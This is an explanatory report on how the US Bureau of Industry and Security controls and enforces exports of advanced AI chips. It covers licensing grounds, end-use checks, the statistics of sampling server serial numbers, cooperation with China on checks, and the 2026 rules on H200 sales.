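# Enforcing US export controls on AI chips: end-use checks abroad and the capacity of the Bureau of Industry and Security

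## How US law controls AI chips and who enforces it

Export controls are government rules on which goods may be sent abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep China from using them for weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses. In many countries, buyers can get the most powerful chips only if BIS has granted the seller a license, which covers a particular buyer and use. It is harder to find out whether the chips stay with that buyer, because a server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits on a pallet and many servers leave factories in Asia without passing through a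 US port.

### Which chips need a license

BIS gives each controlled good a code on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a chip is still controlled once it is installed in a server. Paragraphs marked ".z" in nine other entries cover such products when BIS lists them there for another reason, such as their encryption. The EAR term for all these products is "advanced computing items"; a plainer name is "advanced AI chips".

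The test for a chip is mostly a matter of arithmetic. In October 2022 BIS looked at computing speed and also at the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that had slower links. A year later BIS (2023) replaced that test with a simpler one built on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The factor of two reflects the two operations in each step, and the bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers involved. In practice, one can multiply the manufacturer's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

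Nvidia's H100, which turns up in many of the smuggling cases, is an example. Nvidia's data sheet for the server version lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, which BIS does not count. Without that shortcut the speed is half as high, about 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimeter is high enough, which stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a rougher but similar TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

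### One server, from Taiwan to Malaysia

A factory in Taiwan might build a server with eight H100s and sell it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it on to a data center in Malaysia. The EAR has three terms for movements of goods, and an ordinary chain of sales like this one can involve two of them.

| Movement | Name under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The factory ships the server from Taiwan to Singapore | Reexport (from one foreign country to another) |
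| The distributor sells it to a second company in Singapore | In-country transfer (a new end user in the same country) |
| The new owner ships it from Singapore to Malaysia | Reexport |
| The Malaysian data center sells it to a neighbor, or puts it to a different use | In-country transfer |

Nothing in this example is strictly an export, because an export starts in the United States. If the factory were in Texas, the first shipment would be an export. The difference seldom matters for licensing, because BIS generally writes its requirements for advanced AI chips to cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If the factory ships the server to Malaysia through Singapore, the EAR still treats Malaysia as the destination.

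US law can apply to a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Singaporean distributor because the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two conditions for advanced AI chips. One concerns how the chip is made. It must be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or that relies on a major piece of equipment that is. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with the help of American production tools, so the chip easily meets this condition.

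The other condition concerns where the good is going. In November 2024, the rule covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The D:5 countries and Macau are the restricted countries. Malaysia was in none of the listed groups, so a Taiwanese-built server going to a Malaysian-owned data center could fall outside the rule, unless US law covered it another way, for instance because of its American parts. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended the foreign direct product rule to every destination. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but it kept that extension, as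 the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. Without the extension, a license requirement for Malaysia would have missed many servers built in Taiwan.

### Three ways to need a license

A server can be subject to the EAR without anyone needing a license to move it. Moving advanced AI chips may require a license because of the destination, the location of the buyer's headquarters or the end use.

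The destination is the simplest of these. Since 2023 BIS has required licenses for shipments to China, the other restricted countries, and a wider set of countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, with exceptions for some close partners. On November 19, 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion (the movement of a chip to a user, use or place that BIS did not authorize). Both reexports in the example now need a license, unless the server is going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller files the required reports.

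The headquarters requirement depends on where the buyer's corporate group is based rather than where the chips are shipped. If a Malaysian data center belongs to a group based in Shenzhen, the sale needs a license as though the server were going to China. This has been the law since November 17, 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the strongest chips into a different part of the EAR. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it had not. Exporters therefore have to trace a customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) warned them against checking only the customer's address, using buyers in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates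 and Malaysia as examples.

The scope of this requirement is disputed. The EAR text refers to chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. In November 2026 BIS declared that these words had always covered more than the company that receives the chips. Its reading, quoted in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also includes a Chinese company that buys through others or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some data centers that their owners thought lawful were built with chips shipped without the required license.

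The end use is the third ground for a license, and the newest control of this kind concerns rented computing power. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out a computer was not an export, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, restricts such rentals through a license requirement on the hardware. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules have "AI", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.) Anyone who ships advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from restricted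 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 95 servers with eight H100s each, at about 127,000 TPP per server. The requirement can also arise after the chips are delivered. If the Malaysian data center begins renting to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change in end use counts as an in-country transfer even though the servers do not move.

These grounds differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Shipping papers usually show a destination, though they may be false. Identifying a company's ultimate parent may take some research. An inspector looking at a server cannot see who is using it remotely.

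### What counts as knowledge

The end-use control applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and the foreign direct product rule uses the same word for the destination of a foreign-made chip. The EAR definition of knowledge is broader than the everyday meaning. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, and the government may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

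A red flag is a circumstance that should make a seller suspicious. Red flags have legal weight because a seller can be held to know what it should have found out. BIS publishes a list of them, which includes a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, an order that does not fit the customer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS added five more in the 2023 rule. A seller who sees a red flag must investigate it and hold the shipment unless it finds an innocent explanation. Suppose a distributor in Singapore orders 200 servers from a factory, but owns no data center and will not name its customer. If the factory ships anyway, it may well be held to know what a few questions would have revealed. But shipping a chip without a license to a country for which one is required can bring a civil penalty even if the seller did not know it was breaking the law.

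The November 2026 rule applies this approach to data centers. The exporter must obtain information about the data center's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight reads the rule to mean that if the data center cannot or will not provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter has knowledge. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. The first reading is stricter on paper, but under either one, an exporter that ships without the information bears the legal risk. The burden of checking therefore falls first on private companies, which may not check thoroughly because the seller who asks the fewest questions may make the most sales.

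The EAR also covers people further down the supply chain. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use, service or finance an item they know was shipped in violation of the rules. This is probably why BIS, in its May 2026 guidance, told bona fide data center operators that "until further notice" they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

### Who decides and who enforces

Within BIS, Export Administration writes regulations and handles license applications, and Export Enforcement looks for violations. Export Enforcement has special agents with police powers who investigate, and analysts whose work includes helping to choose which foreign companies to check. It also posts export control officers abroad, who visit those companies and deal with the host governments. These visits, called end-use checks, take place either before BIS decides on a license or after the goods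 have arrived.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any license application BIS receives, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials chaired by the Commerce Department. An agency that objects to the outcome can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order set up this process. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for license applications to export advanced AI chips to restricted countries or to companies based in them, and a presumption of approval for most other applications. It has since adopted separate terms for some chips, including Nvidia's H200.

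*Export Controls* (2025), a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes weaknesses in the review. GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which was spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting anyone. BIS replied that the conditions it removed were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. License conditions matter for enforcement abroad because they are part of what an officer checks a buyer against.

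BIS does not fully control policymaking either. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said the text was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. BIS will still have to enforce the rule.

When Export Enforcement finds a violation, it can pursue a civil case or take the evidence to the Justice Department, which alone can prosecute. A civil case can end in a fine or in an order that bars a company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR. The maximum civil fine for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation and was $374,474 after the January 2025 adjustment. Sales of AI servers are usually large enough that the limit is twice the transaction value, so an illegal sale worth $10 million exposes the seller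 to a fine of up to $20 million. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. The maximum penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors can only try people they can bring before a US court, which is a serious limit when the distributor, the forwarder and the data center are all in Asia.

### The Entity List and the Unverified List

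When a company is beyond its reach, BIS can also cut it off from American goods. It does this through the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Several departments decide together whom to add and remove. Sending a listed party the goods specified in its entry requires a license. Many entries cover everything under the EAR, including ordinary office computers, and license applications for these have little prospect of approval. For some listed companies, BIS adds a footnote that brings more foreign-made goods under US law.

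BIS can list a company without a court conviction, so the list can work faster than a prosecution. Its weakness is that it identifies companies by name, so a buyer can set up a new one under a different name. The seller must then look for red flags again.

The Unverified List is a milder measure. It names foreign parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm through an end-use check, perhaps because nobody was at the address or the host government did not allow the visit. A listing is not a finding of wrongdoing. It removes the license exceptions that would otherwise let some goods go to the company without a license. For goods that need no license, the seller must first obtain a signed statement from the company about how it will use them. Since advanced AI chips mostly need a license for risky destinations anyway, the immediate effect on a chip buyer may be small. The listing is still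 a public warning to other suppliers, and the company can usually get off the list only by letting BIS complete the check.

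## How an end-use check works

In an end-use check, a BIS analyst in Washington picks a transaction, one or two US officials visit the foreign company, and a supervisor who did not take part in the visit grades the check. A pre-license check is meant to establish whether the buyer is a real and reliable company. A post-shipment verification is meant to establish whether the delivered goods are where they should be and the owner is using them as declared.

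The fullest public accounts of the procedure are two audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) covers checks worldwide from 2015 to 2017. Neither audit is about AI chips, but the procedure applies generally to goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

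### Choosing whom to visit

For a pre-license check, analysts review pending license applications to find foreign companies that seem to need a visit. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also request a check. For a post-shipment verification, analysts search past licenses and the electronic filings that exporters submit when goods leave the United States. The filings include goods shipped without a license, which BIS can also check. Before anyone travels, the analyst usually asks the exporter or the freight forwarder for documents. If those settle the concern, there may be no visit.

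These sources are useful for goods that leave from an American port. A server that goes from a Taiwanese factory to Singapore and on to Malaysia would normally produce no US export filing, so an analyst has to learn about the shipment from a license application, a tip, an intelligence report or the seller's own records. A license requirement for Malaysia therefore helps enforcement even when BIS approves every application, because BIS learns from each one who is supposed to have the servers.

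Each year BIS issues a targeting strategy that sets priorities among goods and regions. The Commerce Department OIG interviewed the eight analysts who selected the Russia-related checks and found that most did not know of the strategy or did not use it. None had carried out a risk assessment for the region they covered. One searched shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. The choice of companies to visit therefore depends a good deal on which analyst covers the region. The analysts sifted millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack." They often learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email.

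BIS promised written procedures after the 2020 audit, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data. In 2026 it again agreed to define a method, but it refused to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets a yearly target for end-use checks. That is a fair point, but it doesn't resolve the concern about rushing.

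### Who travels, and with whose permission

An export control officer usually makes the visit. According to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the 12 officers then stationed overseas worked from ten cities, including Singapore, Taipei, Dubai and New Delhi. An officer normally covers the host country and the surrounding countries.

Elsewhere BIS relies on the Sentinel Program, which sends pairs of special agents from the United States. BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015) describes their work as assessing buyers on pending applications, finding out what happened to goods already shipped, and explaining US rules to companies and officials. Each team checks many companies per trip. A visit to Israel in November 2015 included at least 42 checks, so a company is more likely to get an hour or two than a full day. When neither an export control officer nor an agent is available, the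 check is sometimes done by a commercial officer from the US embassy, whose main job is promoting American exports.

None of these visitors has police powers abroad. GAO noted in a January 2004 report on post-shipment verification that even special agents cannot conduct investigations during these visits. Visitors need the company's consent, and in some countries the government's too. The analyst notifies the host government, the company or both, and the visitor arranges the date with the help of the US embassy. Rules vary by country. In 2003, GAO found that Hong Kong and Russia did not require the United States to announce its checks, India had until recently kept American officials out of some sites, and China limited the number of checks each year.

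A company can refuse a visit, but refusal may put it on the Unverified List and make its next license harder to get. This gives a company that needs more American chips a strong reason to cooperate, but has little effect on one that already has all it wanted. Advance notice lets an honest company find its invoices and have the right engineer present, but it also gives a dishonest one time to bring servers back or borrow some before the visit.

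### What the visitor examines

Before the trip, the analyst tries to collect the transaction documents, including the license with its conditions, the export filing, the air waybill or bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and, if possible, pictures of the product. The visitor compares them with what is at the site.

A pre-license check takes place before the goods ship, so the visitor assesses the buyer. If a Malaysian company had applied for 200 servers with eight H100s each, the visitor would want to see whether the address houses a working business, whether the company has the staff and customers to justify the order, and whether the building has enough electricity and cooling for the servers. Contracts with future customers would help show whom the computing power is for. The visitor's recommendation then goes into the license review. BIS writes separate reports on how risky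 a foreign party is, but Energy Department officials told GAO in 2025 that they did not always know when such a report existed.

A post-shipment verification is closer to an inventory. The guidelines that GAO reviewed in 2004 made a visit to the company mandatory and put physical inspection of the goods, or of the records showing what became of them, first among the visitor's duties. The visitor had to determine:

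- whether the goods were at the facility
- whether the company could account for the whole shipment
- whether it was using the equipment as the license stated
- whether there were signs of impropriety
- whether the company's answers were evasive

To check servers, the visiting official walks along the racks and compares serial numbers with the seller's list. The label on the case identifies only the server. The chips inside have their own serial numbers, which the official can read by opening the machine or having someone run Nvidia's management software on it.

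Officials have not always visited the end user or seen the item. GAO reviewed 428 post-shipment verifications from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in countries such as China, India and Russia. In 104 of them, US officials visited the importer rather than the company using the goods, and they still rated 57 of those checks favorable. In 62 of the 428, they gave a favorable rating although no agent had seen the item. When agents visited a Russian importer of thermal cameras, all but one of the cameras were out in the field, and the agents took the importer's word for the rest. Of 25 companies that GAO contacted, nine reported that officials had not asked about the license conditions, and only five had a copy of them.

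These figures are more than twenty years old, and the Commerce Department agreed at the time to improve training and make sure visitors assessed compliance with license conditions. The importer problem is still relevant to AI servers, because the company named on the invoice is often a distributor with an office and no data center. A visit to the distributor can confirm that it exists and has a plausible resale contract, but the servers are somewhere else.

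### Grades and what follows from them

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a grade. The analyst is supposed to enter the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision. BIS currently uses three grades. The last column of the table gives the results of the Russia and Belarus checks that the Commerce Department OIG audited.

| Grade | Meaning | Next step | Checks, fiscal 2022–2023 |
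|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The user is complying with the license and the EAR | None | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Watch List and an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The visitor could not complete the check | Watch List and possible nomination to the Unverified List | 94 |

BIS uses its internal Watch List to screen license applications more closely. The list is not public, so a seller cannot know whether its customer is on it, and it has little effect on sales that need no license. Other suppliers get a warning only if BIS also puts the company on the Unverified List or the Entity List.

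BIS often did not follow up on these checks. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, analysts added the party to the Watch List promptly in only 26 cases and never in 15, and in one case the delay was 706 days. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing on the Unverified List. Analysts told the auditors they should have nominated the party in 19 of the others. One of those 19 involved a company that had supposedly received goods in Hong Kong, did not respond to a request to visit, and had no premises there. The official who tried to check it had recommended listing it. BIS attributed the omission to staff turnover and the Watch List delays to the workload after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

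The records behind the grades were also incomplete. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit for 111 of them. Analysts found most of the missing documents when asked, but for seven checks they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors therefore sometimes decided the grade without seeing the photographs or shipping documents that the visitor had collected.

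An unfavorable grade does not by itself prove a violation. Commerce Department officials told GAO for the 2004 report that it was one lead among many, and that no enforcement case closed by then had begun with a post-shipment verification. Investigations generally take four to five years, according to the Commerce Department OIG, which found that BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the audit period and closed seven. BIS can list a company more quickly, and an October 2022 policy set deadlines for doing so when the company's government blocks a check.

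BIS defended its record by noting that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks (132 of 676) ended in a grade other than favorable, which it took as proof that the checks work. In 94 of those cases, the visitor could not complete the check, which can happen for several reasons, such as the company being a shell or having moved. Only 38 checks, under 6 percent of the total, turned up signs of a violation. The 20 percent figure does suggest that analysts were looking in sensible places. But they chose companies that looked risky, so we can infer little from it about the companies they did not pick.

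### Counting thousands of identical servers

The procedure works best for a large machine that stays put. If a factory in India buys a controlled machine tool, the visitor can find it on the factory floor, read its serial number and see what it is making. An AI data center may have thousands of identical-looking servers, and technicians can take one out of its rack and put it on a truck in an afternoon. The servers may have come through an integrator, which builds chips into servers, and one or more distributors, so the chip's original seller may never have dealt with the data center's operator. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a report from a British think tank, points out that each intermediary adds a chance of diversion and that smugglers have used falsified documents to get past checks on end users.

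An inspector with limited time will check a sample, and probability determines how much that sample can reveal. As an illustration, suppose the Malaysian company received its 200 servers, which contain 1,600 chips, and has since sold 5 percent of the chips (80 chips, or ten servers) to a buyer in China. The inspector has a list of all 1,600 serial numbers, picks 60 at random and looks for each one.

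The chance that any one pick is still there is 0.95. The chance that all 60 are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 0.046. So the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954, or about 95%

The chance of noticing missing chips depends heavily on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the data center. With 16,000 chips and 5 percent missing, 60 checks would do almost as well. If the company has sold only two servers, which is 1 percent of the chips but still worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^60, about 45 percent. The inspector would then need to check about 300 chips to get back to 95 percent.

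In theory, an inspector could get a lot done in a day, but the formula's assumptions tend to fail in practice, mostly in ways that help someone who is hiding something.

The formula depends on a complete list of what was delivered. If the operator supplies the list, it can leave out the servers it sold, and every server on the list will then be present. A list from the manufacturer is much better, but if several distributors handled the servers, there may be no single seller that knows everything that reached the site. If a chip went missing on the way and the data center never recorded it, the data center's records will show no gap.

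The picks also have to be random and independent of each other, because a smuggler is likely to sell whole servers, so the eight chips in a server will usually be missing or present together. Sixty chips chosen at random would be spread over roughly 50 servers, but an inspector in a hurry might open fewer servers and read every number inside. If the inspector reads all 64 numbers in eight servers from the list, the chance of hitting one of the ten missing servers is only about 34 percent. That is far lower than with 60 random picks, even though the inspector has checked slightly more chips.

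An operator can also limit the sample to one hall by saying that the other is closed for maintenance. If the operator has made sure that all the missing servers are from the closed hall, the inspector cannot detect the shortfall, however many serial numbers they read. The restriction would do little harm if the missing servers were spread evenly between the halls. The inspector can record the refusal and recommend an unverified grade, but cannot insist on entering.

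Management software can quickly list every chip in the building, but the list comes from the operator's own computers, and a dishonest operator could alter it. A sensible approach would be to take the full list and physically check a random sample of the chips on it. Labels can be altered too, so it helps to open some of the machines.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the inspector chose 60 chips at random from the manufacturer's list, could enter every room and found all 60. The inspector could conclude that probably fewer than 5 percent of the listed chips were missing that day, but not that none were missing or that none would be missing a month later. The operator could sell fifty servers the next morning, and BIS would have no reason to know until someone came back. BIS did a little over 1,440 end-use checks in a year, for all controlled goods in 60 countries, so a return visit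 may not happen for a long time, if at all. Remote checks of a chip's location could cover the time between visits if BIS could trust them.

An inspector also learns little about remote users from finding every chip in place. Customer contracts, billing records and network logs might reveal them, if the operator produces these and the inspector understands them. Unlike reading serial numbers, this might take technical expertise. When GAO surveyed the agents who had done these visits, over three-quarters of the 26 who replied had received no training in electronics or telecommunications. BIS has sometimes sent specialists. In February 2003, a team of Commerce and Defense engineers spent a day learning about semiconductor manufacturing tools and then inspected some in China to see whether the owner was complying with the license.

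GAO and the Commerce Department have disagreed about how much to expect from end-use checks. GAO concluded in 2004 that the checks gave only limited assurance, though it allowed that the prospect of one may deter some buyers. The department replied that GAO had overestimated their role in ensuring compliance. GAO then quoted the department's own June 2000 guidance, which described the checks as the first line of defense against illegal transfers once goods have left the country. For AI chips, GAO's view of their role seems to me more accurate, since a visit is still the main way for an American official to see a server that has already been delivered.

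### What exporters have to find out for themselves

The government never checks most sales, so only the seller's own checks apply to every customer. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025, lists 11 new red flags and seven steps that sellers should take, especially with new customers. They also apply to buyers inside the United States, because a chip sold there can later be smuggled out.

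Several red flags can indicate that a customer is a front. It may have bought no advanced AI chips before the controls began in October 2022, or its purchases may have risen sharply afterward. It may order more chips to a home address than one person could use. It may have little online presence, or a website that differs in suspicious ways between English and another language. Its address may be a law office or virtual office, or may be close to that of a company on a US restricted list. The ultimate consignee may be a freight forwarder or bank, which has no obvious need for AI chips.

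Other warning signs concern where the chips will go and who will use them. One is that the seller cannot find out the installation address or where the customer's parent company is based. Another is that the buyer's address is in a country for which the chips need a license. It is also a warning sign if the data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, or if a company that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

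BIS recommends that the seller look up when the customer was founded and who owns it, tell the customer that the goods are subject to the EAR, and obtain a signed end-user certification. BIS suggests that the certification give the delivery and installation addresses, the headquarters of the customer and of the end user, and what the customer will do with the chips, including the name of the next buyer if it will resell them. The data center should also attest in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS calls it good practice for suppliers to visit the site or send independent auditors. It wants extra scrutiny of data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run about 1,000 servers, roughly ten times the number needed to reach the threshold for rented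 computing power in the November 2026 rule.

These signs are mainly useful in combination, because some are weak on their own. An honest company founded in 2023 to rent out AI chips would still show the first sign, and a new data center may well have a poor website.

A seller is well placed to check its customers because it deals with them before every order, holds the serial numbers, and can refuse to ship or provide support. But most of what BIS suggests collecting is the customer's own account of itself, and anyone planning to divert 200 servers will sign a certification that the servers will stay in Malaysia. Even an honest distributor sees only its own sales, so it cannot tell that a small company has also been ordering from four of its competitors, though a BIS analyst with license applications and intelligence reports might. Sellers also have a reason not to ask questions, because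 they want to make the sale, and the auditors they hire can face a similar pressure, because a bad report may lose them a client.

The timing also differs, because nearly all of the recommended checks come before the sale and BIS did not ask suppliers to return once the servers were running. If a customer passes every check in January and sells the servers in June, the exporter's records will still show no problem.

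## Checks in China and the licensing of H200 sales

BIS can visit a company in China only when the Ministry of Commerce in Beijing agrees, whereas in many countries the company itself decides whether to let an American inspector in. An honest Chinese buyer may therefore fail a check it would have passed, because the ministry refused the visit. The ministry's refusal can also spare a dishonest buyer from having to refuse the visit itself. The problem has grown since January 2026, when BIS opened the way to licensed sales in China of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, because compliance with the sales terms would have to be checked there.

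### Visits by arrangement with Beijing

The arrangement grew out of an earlier trade in high-performance computers. These were the subject of most of the first hundred end-use checks in China, a total the Commerce Department announced in 2000. The department's officials worked with the predecessor of China's commerce ministry and still had other checks to complete. Over the next few years BIS complained that China was not cooperating, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. In April 2004 a Chinese vice minister of commerce and the under secretary who ran BIS exchanged letters that set out stronger procedures for visits.

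Both governments stood to gain from the deal. In its annual report for fiscal 2004, BIS presented it as part of an effort to expand trade in controlled goods with China, because American officials could license goods more confidently if they could see where the goods went. That October Kenneth Juster, the under secretary, told reporters that his teams were making visits on the schedule worked out in April, without "any resistance", and had found no diversions. But the schedule was set so far ahead that companies had ample warning.

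The checks also covered few licenses. GAO counted 26,340 licenses for exports of civilian goods with military uses in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, 28 percent of them for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. If each of the 428 post-shipment verifications that GAO reviewed for these countries covered one license, they would amount to about 6 percent of the licenses for these countries.

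The ministry also has a role before the sale. For some licensed exports, the applicant must ask the Chinese importer to obtain an End-User Statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The same ministry can therefore vouch for a buyer before export and later decide whether US officials may inspect the goods.

The arrangement's weakness was that BIS had no fixed response if China stopped agreeing to visits. By October 2022 the Chinese government "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years", BIS official Kevin Kurland later said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

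### The deadlines of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the day it announced the first controls on AI chips, BIS set deadlines. Matthew Axelrod, its top enforcement official, issued a memorandum on what the agency would do when a foreign government prevented a check. EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* describes two periods:

- BIS requests a check. If the host government's inaction has prevented it 60 days later, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List.
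- If the government keeps BIS from completing the check for another 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on the Entity List.

A company could thus lose access to nearly all American goods about four months after a request for a check went unanswered. BIS (2022) made the second step possible by amending the EAR so that a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" could count as a reason for adding a company to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily (2022) quoted Axelrod as saying that the aim was to prevent diversion that BIS could not rule out. The policy also penalizes a company for its government's conduct, which gives the company a reason to press the ministry to allow a visit.

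BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine others, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. The 31 additions included YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. For companies already on the list, the second period started immediately and ended on December 6.

China let the visits resume. BIS completed over 130 checks there in the year after the announcement, Kurland said. BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. BIS also added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, but it cited the risk that YMTC would supply Huawei and Hikvision, which were already listed, so the case is weak evidence about the deadlines.

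The pandemic may also explain the gap and the recovery, since China closed its borders to most travelers in 2020. But BIS completed the checks behind the December removals before China reopened its borders in January 2023, which suggests that the deadlines caused much of the recovery. Kurland's total includes completed checks on all kinds of goods, whether or not the results were favorable.

Access also achieves little if BIS does not use it. A separate June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS was not effectively monitoring post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. BIS managers had not made sure that officials carried out the open verifications that the auditors reviewed, and they did not always approve the completed ones on time. Concessions from the Chinese ministry would not fix these failures, because they occurred in Washington.

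### The rule of January 15, 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, put this into the regulations by moving some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS and the other departments can still refuse an application.

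A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, roughly 15,800, but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for an H200 sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, or to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff on them. This route also helps enforcement because the shipments then appear in US export filings.

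To get case-by-case review, the applicant must make a series of certifications. BIS can consider an application before it has them if the applicant promises to supply them before export.

| Condition | Who vouches for it | Can BIS check it after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| US supply: the sale delays no US order and takes no factory capacity from US buyers | The exporter, with supporting data | Orders, yes; factory capacity, hardly |
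| Volume: China and Macau get at most half the computing power of that model shipped to US customers | The exporter | Yes, from sales and customs records |
| Testing: a laboratory confirms the specifications of each shipment | An independent US laboratory | Little need, as testing comes before export |
| End use: no military, weapons or blacklisted user, including by remote access | The exporter | Partly, through visits and intelligence |
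| Security: physical protection and customer screening at the recipient | The recipient, through the exporter | Yes, if the Chinese ministry allows a visit |
| Remote users: a list of cloud customers from China and seven other countries | The recipient, through the exporter | Only with the recipient's own records |

The supply and volume conditions protect American customers, and BIS can test them from within the United States by asking Nvidia for its order book and US buyers whether their deliveries were late. The promise about factory capacity is harder to test. Nvidia had largely wound down H200 production when Chinese orders arrived, and it restarted the line in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). BIS would have to judge whether TSMC would otherwise have used that capacity for newer chips bound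 for American data centers.

The volume cap is more generous than a yearly quota would be, because it equals half of everything shipped to US customers since the model went on sale. It grows with each new US sale.

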